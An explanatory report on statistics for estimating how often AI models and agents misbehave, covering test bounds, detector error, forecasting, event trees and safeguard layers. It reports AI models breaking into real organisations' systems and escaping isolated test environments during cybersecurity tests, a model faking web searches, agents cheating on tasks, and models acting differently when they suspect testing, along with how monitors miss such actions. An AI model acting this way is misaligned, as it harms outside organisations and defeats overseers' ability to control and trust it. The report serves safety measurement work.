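Gray Swan, which tests AI models for hazards, reports how often attackers get past a model's safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of a "break" within one attempt to obtain help with chemical weapons. An attacker can try again, though. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once:

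1 − (1 − 0.014)^50 ≈ 0.51

Gray Swan's public competitions show that attempts are not independent. In one of them, apparently the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The average participant made more than 1,200 attempts, so if every attempt had the same 2.8% chance, practically everyone would have succeeded. Only 1,179 people (26%) did. Success was concentrated among certain people, and probably among certain models too, since the success rate per attempt in the November contest ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest. A developer worried about skilled attackers would learn more from the success rate per person or per determined campaign than from the average rate per attempt.

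An agent can misbehave in a much larger share of its tasks than of its outputs, because one task contains many outputs. In a document on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, where a completion is a single output from the model. A long coding task can involve hundreds of outputs. If a task took 300 and each carried an independent 0.01% chance, about 3% of tasks would contain the unwanted action. Customers who hand over whole tasks need the rate per task.

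### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a developer runs n independent trials and sees no misbehaviour. The true rate could still be above zero, because a rare event may simply not have come up. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

An upper bound is the highest rate still compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence. If n tests produce no misbehaviour, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 3/n, because a higher true rate would give a clean result less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the choice of 95%, and for 99% confidence it is 4.6.

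By this rule, 300 clean trials show that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 show that it is below 0.1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. Many developers could run that many short chat prompts, but few could run three million agent tasks that each take hours. Readers can therefore learn little from a report of no cases unless they know how many trials were run.

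### When the test finds failures

The same reasoning works when the developer does see failures. With k failures in n trials, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. Statisticians call the result an exact bound, because it comes from the binomial distribution itself and not from the bell-curve approximation, which works badly when failures are few. Any statistics package will solve it. When failures are rare, the bound is close to a fixed number divided by n:

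| Failures seen | Upper bound (95%, one-sided) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 ÷ n |
| 1 | 4.74 ÷ n |
| 2 | 6.30 ÷ n |
| 3 | 7.75 ÷ n |
| 5 | 10.51 ÷ n |
| 10 | 16.96 ÷ n |

The developer of the invented agent runs 30,000 test tasks, and the agent uses a stray credential in 3 of them. The estimated rate is 3 ÷ 30,000, or 0.01%. Customers run 1 million tasks a day across the five products, so the developer expects 100 events a day. The upper bound on the rate is 7.75 ÷ 30,000, or about 0.0258%, which gives roughly 258 events a day. The matching lower bound gives about 27 events a day. An acceptance criterion should use the upper bound, since otherwise a developer could pass by running a small test and getting lucky.

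Even if the test had found no events in 30,000 tasks, the upper bound on the rate would have been 3 ÷ 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, that would allow up to 100 events a day.

A small real sample gives much wider limits. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a cybersecurity exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in 9 of 43 runs. That gives an estimate of 21%, with exact lower and upper bounds of about 11% and 34%. The sample is large enough to show that the behaviour was common in that setting, but too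 small to show that a behaviour is rare, since even 43 runs without it would have left an upper bound of nearly 7%.

These bounds assume that the developer fixed the size of the test in advance and did not change the model during the test. If the developer of the invented agent retrained it on the three failures and reran the same 30,000 tasks, a clean second result would mostly show that the agent had learned those three tasks, so a fair second test would have to use new tasks.

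### When test items resemble one another

The formulas also assume that trials are independent, and test items seldom are. Developers often write a few hundred situations and generate many variants of each. If the model handles one variant safely, it will probably handle its siblings safely too, so each extra variant adds less information than a fresh situation would. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as:

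effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group, from 0 for unrelated items to 1 for items that always give the same result.

Anthropic's sandbox test shows how much correlation between scenarios can matter. It uses about 1,700 scenarios but only 26 sandboxes, or around 65 per sandbox. 杨 reports that unauthorised use fell to 0% for five models when Anthropic combined several safeguards. If each of those models had no failures in 1,700 independent scenarios, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.18%. With a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same sandbox, the effective number of trials drops to about 230 and the bound rises to 1.3%. If every scenario in a sandbox gave the same result, there would be only 26 effective trials and the bound would be about 11%.

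If a test finds no failures, the developer can't tell from it whether failures cluster, so they have to assume a value for the correlation, perhaps based on an earlier model that did fail. They should state that value.

An average across scenarios can also hide whether misbehaviour is concentrated in a few of them. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks as a mean over 25 scenarios, and gives Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon a rate of 8.0%. An agent would score 8% if it cheated every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23, or if it cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario. In the first case the developer may have two specific problems to fix, while in the second it has a general tendency to address. Publishing results for each scenario would let readers distinguish the two cases.

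### Correcting for an imperfect detector

People can't read 30,000 transcripts of an agent's work, so developers generally use another model to flag misbehaviour. Such a detector makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of real misbehaviour that it flags, and its specificity is the share of innocent behaviour that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged rate therefore mixes real cases with false alarms:

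observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with 60% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity flags 1% of runs. The true rate is (0.01 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.6 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.005 ÷ 0.595, or about 0.84%. In 100,000 runs, there would be 1,000 flags. About 840 runs would contain real misbehaviour, of which the detector would catch 504 and miss 336. The other 496 flags would be false alarms. The observed 1% is close to the true rate only because the missed cases and false alarms partly offset each other.

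When misbehaviour is rare, the corrected rate is very sensitive to the detector's specificity. If the specificity were 99%, false alarms would account for every flag and the corrected rate would be zero. If it were 99.9%, the corrected rate would be 1.5%. A developer that has checked its detector on only a few hundred runs without misbehaviour can't distinguish a specificity of 99% from one of 99.9%.

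The formula alone is useless at the invented agent's rate, because a detector with 99.5% specificity would raise about 150 false alarms in 30,000 test tasks, against three real events. It would raise about 5,000 in a day of customer traffic. The developer therefore has people review every flag, which removes nearly all the false alarms, so the estimate only needs correcting for missed events. If the detector's sensitivity were 60%, the three confirmed events would imply about five in total, and the estimate would rise from 100 events a day to 167. The example assumes that the detector missed nothing, which a real developer would have to justify.

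A single sensitivity figure would be hard to justify, because sensitivity varies with the kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic checked afterwards whether one of its monitors would have flagged them. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions during an attack by Claude Opus 4.7, but only around 1% of those in the incident involving Mythos 5. A sensitivity measured on the first incident would have been far too high for the second. Developers usually measure sensitivity on examples they already know about, so the measured value is likely to be too high for misbehaviour nobody has thought of.

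### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

Since running three million clean trials is often impractical, researchers have looked for ways to predict rare behaviour from smaller tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a model's outputs vary between runs, so a prompt that produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one on the thousandth try. The paper estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it triggers the behaviour, by sampling many outputs or by reading probabilities directly from the model. Because each prompt gets a probability instead of a pass or fail, a test with no failures still gives information about how close the model came to failing.

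Most of the risk comes from the few worst prompts, and a larger deployment will include worse prompts than a small test did. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test:

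log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Extending the line to a larger n predicts the score of the worst prompt in a larger deployment.

As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−3. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when the number of prompts rises tenfold. If the straight line continues, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold rise, so one prompt in 10,000 would have a probability of at least 10^−2.25, or 0.6%, and one in 100,000 at least 10^−1.69, or about 2%. A prompt that fails one time in 50 would probably appear among 100,000 users' requests, even though no prompt in the test came close to that rate.

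Jones and colleagues tested the method by making forecasts from small sets of prompts and comparing them with results from much larger sets. For requests for help with dangerous substances, they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were. The average error was about a factor of 50, so a minority of forecasts were far off, presumably where the probabilities were tiny. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the prompts. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

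Jones and colleagues also tested the forecasting method on behaviour closer to that of the invented agent. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, of the kind companies use to adapt a model to their business, and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of how many sets of instructions would lead to such an answer were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000. They acknowledge that choosing an answer on a questionnaire is very different from taking an action in a real system.

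The largest limitation is that the test and deployment prompts came from the same source. In practice the two can differ, because attackers change their approach when one fails and customers put a more capable model to new uses. The experiments also extended forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000. A developer that uses 30,000 test tasks to forecast a year of 365 million tasks extends the forecast by a factor of about 12,000, and no experiment has checked whether the straight line holds that far.

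The method suggests a better way to use some of the invented agent's testing budget. Running each of 30,000 tasks once produced three events. Running the few hundred most suspicious tasks several hundred times each would show whether those events were rare accidents on ordinary tasks or came from a few tasks that reliably trigger the behaviour.

### Replaying real conversations

A test can match the deployment more closely if the developer builds it from what users actually ask. OpenAI tried this with about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. An automated audit then looked for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour, and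 AI graders counted 20 known kinds, such as deceiving users about tool use. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic to compare each forecast with the outcome.

The most rigorous part of the study concerned GPT-5.4, for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the actual rates, although they had improved the forecasting method after the model's release. Across this and two earlier releases, forecast and actual rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

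The replay was much better than OpenAI's usual tests at predicting which misbehaviours would become more or less common. Among those whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. A set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused trouble before, was correct in 7 of 13. The lower score is to be expected, because such prompts are good for finding weaknesses but do not represent what users ask.

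The previous model's rate was a harder baseline to beat. The replay was closer to the real rate for 11 of 20 misbehaviours, and its average score was no better. It did better where behaviour had changed, coming closer in 8 of 11 comparisons. For a minor update, the previous model's measured rate may therefore serve just as well. The replay is worth running when a new model might behave differently, and developers seldom know in advance whether it will.

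One forecast badly underestimated the rate of what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live product, which they consider fixable. If the estimate of 100 events a day for the invented agent were too low by the same factor, the real number would be about 2,100, far above the upper bound of 258. The bound accounts only for chance in which tasks the developer tested, not for differences between the test and the product.

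Replaying conversations can also miss rare events. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of 1 million. They suggest that developers could deliberately oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling. To avoid reporting a rate of zero when they find no cases, they calculate the rate as (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1) for K cases in N replies. With no cases in 100,000 replies, this gives 0.5 per 100,000. The adjustment is convenient for comparing forecasts, but the result is not an upper bound, which would be six times as high.

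The forecasts also apply only to the traffic they were based on. OpenAI left out business customers, developers who build on its models, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed their data to be used. The same graders judged both the forecasts and the outcomes, so a type of misbehaviour they consistently overlook would be missing from both, and the forecasts would still match the outcomes.

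Agents are harder to replay because an unreleased agent with access to live systems might cause the damage that the developer wants to predict. In a study of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They gave that model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A model used to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated one for real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%. The developer of the invented agent could use the same method, provided the copied environment also contained the stray credentials found in real customers' environments.

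Outsiders can make similar but less accurate estimates from public data. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three models. The resulting estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent data. An independent auditor could therefore roughly check whether a developer's published rates for a chat product are plausible, but no one has shown that public data would work for agents.

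### Searching past transcripts

Developers can also search records of what their models have already done. Anthropic did so in July 2026, after learning that a faulty setup had connected some cybersecurity tests to the open internet. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the fault until Anthropic added extra monitoring. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, and in some runs it broke into real organisations' systems.

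The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to carry out the search, which missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff discovered the set in August while assembling records for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. The error therefore occurred in collecting the transcripts, before anyone judged the ones in that set.

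Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, and no others of similar or greater severity.

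The rate of misbehaviour should be calculated only over runs in which the model had an opportunity to attack a real system. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million, but that rate is misleadingly reassuring because most of those transcripts gave the model no such opportunity. The first search found six runs in 141,000 transcripts, or about 4 per 100,000, which is nearly 3,000 times higher. In AISI's runs, where the model had open internet access and was pursuing a cybersecurity challenge, 9 of 43 involved unsanctioned actions. Anthropic also built a simulated version of one incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Anthropic warns that this rate is probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the model.

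The wide search is better evidence about the number of incidents than about a rate. It suggests that there were few other incidents as serious, provided it would have caught them. It found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but that result is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47% at 95% confidence, even if the four were independent. The searchers also already knew about these cases. A developer could test such a search more thoroughly by having people who did not design it write invented incidents, planting these among the transcripts, and counting how many the search finds.

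After release, the invented agent's own traffic would soon give a better estimate than any test. If the developer counted 100 events in the first day's million tasks, the upper bound for that day would fall from 258 to about 118. But customers would bear the risk while the developer counted, so a small release should come before a large one. A trial limited to 1% of traffic would produce about one event a day at the estimated rate, and would reach 30,000 tasks, the size of the test, in three days.

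## Estimating the harm that gets past all the safeguards

The invented coding agent tries to use stray credentials about 100 times a day, but safeguards can stop most of those attempts, and many of the rest will do little damage. To estimate the residual risk, the developer has to follow an attempt through each safeguard to the harm, and put a number on every step:

harm per year = attempts per year × chance that every safeguard fails × chance of serious harm if they do × average size of that harm

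### Event trees

Engineers draw this chain as an event tree, a diagram that starts with one unwanted event and splits wherever more than one thing could happen next. Each branch has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of the outcome at its end.

For the invented agent, the starting event is an attempt to use a stray credential. Two safeguards could stop the attempt from reaching the customer's data, the monitor and an access check that refuses any credential not on the list issued for the task. The developer switched both off for its test of 30,000 tasks. Suppose it then tries each safeguard separately on planted attempts and finds that each misses 10% of them.

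The tree then has three splits: whether the monitor stops the attempt, whether the access check stops it if the monitor doesn't, and whether the customer permanently loses data if neither does. For the second split, the developer needs the chance that the access check fails on attempts the monitor has missed. That can be much higher than the 10% failure rate the developer measured across all attempts.

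### Why the miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

If the two safeguards failed independently, 1% of attempts (10% × 10%), or one a day, would get past both. But that calculation doesn't hold when there is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. In the invented example, the monitor and the access check consult the same list of issued credentials. If the list is out of date and still includes a key from an earlier task, both safeguards will let the agent use it.

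Reliability engineers often allow for this with the beta-factor model. If q is each safeguard's miss rate and β is the share of its failures that come from a shared cause, then:

chance that both fail ≈ βq + ((1 − β) × q)²

With q at 10% and β at a tenth, this gives 0.01 + 0.0081, or about 1.8%. A small amount of sharing almost doubles the joint failure rate, so the access check fails on about 18% of the attempts that get past the monitor.

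Shared causes of failure also limit how much another safeguard can help. A third independent safeguard with a 10% miss rate would cut joint failures from 1% to 0.1%. If all three relied on the same faulty list, joint failures would fall only from 1.8% to about 1.1%, because the 1% caused by the list would remain. The developer would do better to give the access check its own source of information.

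Safeguards can fail together even when they share no components, because some attempts are harder to catch than others. Suppose a tenth of attempts are hard, and each of two safeguards misses 55% of those and 5% of the rest. Each safeguard then misses 10% of all attempts. About 30% of the hard attempts (0.55²) and 0.25% of the easy ones (0.05²) get past both, which comes to 3.3% of all attempts.

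The remedy is to test the safeguards together as well as separately. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, recommends both because separate tests locate the weakness in a component, while combined tests can reveal problems among components that each work correctly alone. If the invented developer planted 1,000 attempts with both safeguards on, about 10 would be expected to get past both if the safeguards failed independently, and about 18 given the shared list.

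A safeguard may also miss the same problems as the tests that preceded it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rates harm from pervasive but undetected misalignment as somewhat likely to be mitigated. The blogger thezvi (2026) disagrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reasoning that if the developer failed to detect such misalignment, it probably failed to mitigate it too. On this reasoning, an event tree should assign a monitor a higher chance of failing on behaviour that the developer's tests missed than on behaviour the developer already knows about.

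### From failures to serious losses

With the shared cause included, the invented agent's attempts divide as follows:

| Path through the tree | Share of attempts | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor stops the attempt | 90% | 32,850 |
| The monitor misses it and the access check stops it | 8.2% | 2,989 |
| Both miss it, without serious harm | 1.8% | 660 |
| Both miss it, with serious harm | 0.0018% | 0.66 |

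About 1.8 attempts a day, or 660 a year, get past both safeguards. The developer assumes that one in 1,000 of these causes serious harm, meaning a permanent loss of customer data. That gives 0.66 serious events a year, or 1.7 if the agent makes 258 attempts a day, the upper bound from the test.

The best estimate is within the developer's limit of one permanent loss a year but the upper bound is not, so the developer has not yet shown that the agent meets its own criterion. Working backwards, it can also find the highest misbehaviour rate that the limit allows with these safeguards:

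1 ÷ (365 × 0.0181 × 0.001) ≈ 151 attempts a day, or about 0.015% of tasks

If losses occur independently, an expected 0.66 events a year means about a 48% chance of at least one loss in a year (1 − e^(−0.66)). At the upper bound, the chance is about 82%.

The developer calculates expected harm by multiplying the number of serious events by the average size of a loss. An average can hide a small chance of a much larger loss, such as the destruction of a hospital's only copy of its records. It is safer to split the last branch by size of loss and report each outcome separately.

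The one-in-1,000 figure is the least certain number in the example. The developer can't observe it in a test environment that contains no real data. The developer could get a better figure by examining what the stray credentials in customers' systems give access to, and how many of those customers keep backups that the agent can't reach.

### Estimating misuse from red-team effort

The number of attempts to misuse a model depends partly on how much effort its safeguards require. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could convert that effort into a yearly risk figure. The example covers people with little expertise and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help.

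The developer starts with a red team, people it pays to get past its safeguards. They try to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests that experts have chosen as representative. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The developer then plots a curve for each red-teamer, showing requests fulfilled against hours spent. It doesn't ban red-teamers' accounts in the main test, but adds the time they would have lost to a ban, which it estimates with a separate team.

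Next, the developer puts the curves into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. The basic formula for yearly risk is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of succeeding after working for time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to work. The formula represents safeguards as added time. Someone who needs r requests and can make Q a day would finish in r ÷ Q days on an unprotected model. With safeguards, reaching the same chance of success takes r ÷ Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the extra time estimated from the red team's results. The risk model's output is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk if nobody had released the assistant.

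As an invented example, suppose 20 people a year would each work for at least 60 days, which on an unprotected model would give each a 5% chance of success. That makes one expected success a year. If safeguards add 90 days and only four of the 20 would persist for 150 days, the expected number falls to 0.2, plus the smaller chances of those who give up sooner.

The weakest assumption is that the assistant affects the risk only through time. The whole estimate therefore depends on how long would-be attackers would persist. No test of a model can measure this, so the developer has to get it from a survey of experts. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They acknowledge that some of its six assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make each one conservative, so that errors overstate the risk.

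Another of the six treats attempts as independent. That fails if someone publishes a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to answer what it should refuse, because many people can then use it at once (a common-cause failure across attackers). Clymer and colleagues address this by simulating a release in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. With their example settings, risk takes three months to rise above the limit, since a novice needs time to use the new help. A developer that promises to fix its safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. They acknowledge that the argument doesn't extend to harms someone could cause within days.

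### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Much of this work relies on expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists to estimate quantities nobody has measured. SaferAI, the nonprofit whose staff scored the safety frameworks, has used it in quantitative risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do.

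The inputs are AI models' scores on cybersecurity benchmarks and the experts' judgements of what those scores imply for each step. SaferAI gathered the judgements in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see the rest of the group's answers and then revise their own. It also used language models as simulated experts. A computer then repeatedly draws values from the ranges of estimates, which produces a spread of possible harm rather than a single figure.

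The weakest assumption is that experts can convert a benchmark score into a probability of real-world success. Few have seen an attack both with and without help from a model at that level, and a new model may be unlike any they have seen. Agreement among experts gives limited reassurance, because people who have read the same papers can make the same mistake. Developers that use expert estimates should publish the range as well as the average, and test the experts' accuracy with some questions whose answers are known.

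### OpenAI's four layers

The Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards into five kinds, which act at different points in an event tree. Two of them, limiting what a model can do and training it to behave well, reduce the number of harmful attempts. Two others, detection systems and access controls, stop attempts under way. The fifth, support for outside defenders (such as early warnings), reduces the harm from attempts that succeed. The forum's process starts from tests of the safeguards and a description of the threats, and ends with a judgement on whether the residual risk is acceptable.

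The weakest assumption in that process is that a strong layer can make up for a weak one. For example, the forum suggests that a model with stronger behavioural training might need fewer access restrictions, but it also calls the reliability of such training an open question.

OpenAI set out its own layers in November 2026. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes four of them and the evidence for each:

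| Layer | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Make the model behave as its developers intend | Tests for specific failures and replays of recorded coding work before staff use the model, with more tests before public release |
| Security and isolation | Limit the files, tools and networks the model can reach | Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out, but models reached the internet in July and September |
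| Blocking safeguards | Judge requests and actions, and stop dangerous ones | Automated attacks and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders |
| Monitoring and response | Find abnormal behaviour and intervene | Detection within 15 minutes in the September incident |

This evidence shows that OpenAI tests each layer, and the September incident shows that one layer can catch another's failure. None of it gives a miss rate, so an outsider could draw OpenAI's event tree but could not assign probabilities to its branches. OpenAI itself does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that the company did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

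OpenAI also relies on the four layers to different degrees at different stages. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once staff use a model in their ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and internal messages, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment, classifiers (models that flag dangerous content or behaviour) and monitoring. After public release, it adds investigations of suspicious users. Each stage therefore needs its own event tree, and an estimate that assumed all four layers were at full strength throughout would be too low.

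The speed of the response matters as much as detection. In September, a person began checking three minutes after the monitors detected the behaviour, but according to 日本時事新聞 the work stopped only after two and a half hours. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set a rule that staff should pause the activity after an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the September alert fell under that rule, the response was much too slow.

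OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Halting the output is only the last step, and the delay in September came before it. OpenAI now also pauses work automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The invented agent can delete a database in seconds, so its developer should count a detection as a success only if it comes before the damage.

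The monitoring layer has its own stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated stages before people respond: probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews the monitored model's actions, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation. The probes check every token (a fragment of text) and forward possible problems to the next stage. Such stages reduce false alarms, but later stages can't catch what earlier ones miss, because each receives only the cases the previous one forwarded. If each of three stages forwarded 95% of real misbehaviour, together they would miss about 14%. OpenAI also audits its internal traffic, which could reveal what the probes miss.

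OpenAI has taken steps to keep a single cause from defeating several safeguards at once. After the July incident, it removed shared services that might be vulnerable and redesigned its controls so that one compromised service would not open a route to the internet. After September, it added blocks in two independent layers. It expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. The defending models may share weaknesses with the models they watch if both come from the same family.

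### Checking that a safeguard is running

The calculations so far take for granted that every safeguard is switched on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months. However well a classifier performs in tests, it stops nothing in traffic that it doesn't see, and a test on a correctly configured copy won't reveal the gap. The developer has to include coverage in the miss rate:

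real miss rate = (1 − coverage) + coverage × measured miss rate

A monitor that misses 10% of attempts but covers only 90% of traffic really misses 19%.

Suppose attempts are spread evenly across the invented agent's five products, and a configuration error left the monitor off in one of them for eleven months. Only the access check would block attempts in that product, so two of its 20 daily attempts would succeed instead of about 0.36. Over eleven months, this would add about 550 successful attempts and 0.55 serious events. The yearly total would rise from 0.66 to about 1.2, which is over the limit, but the monitor's test results would not change.

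Developers can also choose to leave monitoring coverage incomplete. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not applied it to all training and other model runs that used tools.

The example safety case from Clymer and colleagues offers little support for its claim that safeguards will stay in place. The claim rests on the developer's procedures and on the view that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Neither would rule out an accident inside the company.

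Developers can check that each safeguard is running on every request by comparing the number of requests served with the number the safeguard examined, and by regularly sending a harmless test case through every product to confirm that the safeguard flags it. They can also design the product to stop working if a safeguard fails. For example, OpenAI built Control Room so that research models' output stops if Control Room fails.

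### The charge of false precision

A figure such as 0.66 serious events a year, like a numerical limit on risk, can look like a measurement even though parts of it are guesses. Anthropic's risk report similarly splits risk into the probability of a problem, the harm it would cause and the share of that harm left unmitigated. Thezvi accepts that this breakdown is true by definition but doubts it helps if nobody can measure the parts.

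The best reply is that the chain exposes assumptions that a word such as "low" would hide. A reader of the invented developer's calculation can change one input at a time and find out which of them matter:

| Change to the calculation | Serious events a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66 |
| No shared causes of failure | 0.37 |
| Half of failures share a cause | 1.9 |
| Misbehaviour at its upper bound | 1.7 |
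| One in 100 successful attempts does serious harm | 6.6 |

The assumption about harm can change the result more than the statistical uncertainty in the misbehaviour rate can. The developer would therefore learn more from studying its customers' backups than from running another 30,000 test tasks. It could not have known this from an overall verdict of low risk.

The reply has limits, because readers can only vary the inputs they are given. An event tree has no branch for a failure that nobody thought of, and a developer that wants a low estimate can choose each guess to produce one. Publishing the tree with the source of every number makes guesses chosen this way easier to catch.

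## Stating the uncertainty that testing leaves

The estimate for the invented coding agent came to 0.66 serious losses of customer data a year, or 1.7 if the agent misbehaves as often as the test's upper bound allows. The higher figure accounts for sampling error, the possibility that the 30,000 test tasks happened to contain unusually few failures. The developer also has to say how well it thinks the test predicts the agent's behavior with real customers, and whether it has considered every serious way the agent could cause harm.

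| Source of doubt | The invented agent | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Three failures in 30,000 tasks fit anything from 27 to 258 events a day | More test tasks |
| Whether the test shows real behaviour | The agent may behave better because it recognises the test | Comparing test results with real use |
| Whether the list of dangers is complete | The agent may destroy data without using a stray credential | Incident reports, and reviewers who look for other routes to harm |

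Running ten times as many test tasks, with failures at the same rate, would lower the upper bound from 258 events a day to about 136. It would not reduce the other two doubts, and a developer that reports only a confidence interval leaves both out.

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* similarly distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance. Assessors face uncertainty when they know which factors matter but can't describe the likelihood or the effects precisely, and ignorance when they are unaware of some of the factors. HSE also distinguishes uncertainty caused by sparse data, which confidence limits can represent, from doubt about whether the assessor has modelled the process correctly.

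### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, is now common in frontier models and can change how they behave. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That figure does not measure how often the suspicion changed the model's behavior.

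Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's suspicion to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic published almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect. Without that information, readers can't tell whether to raise or lower the measured rate of misbehaviour, or by how much.

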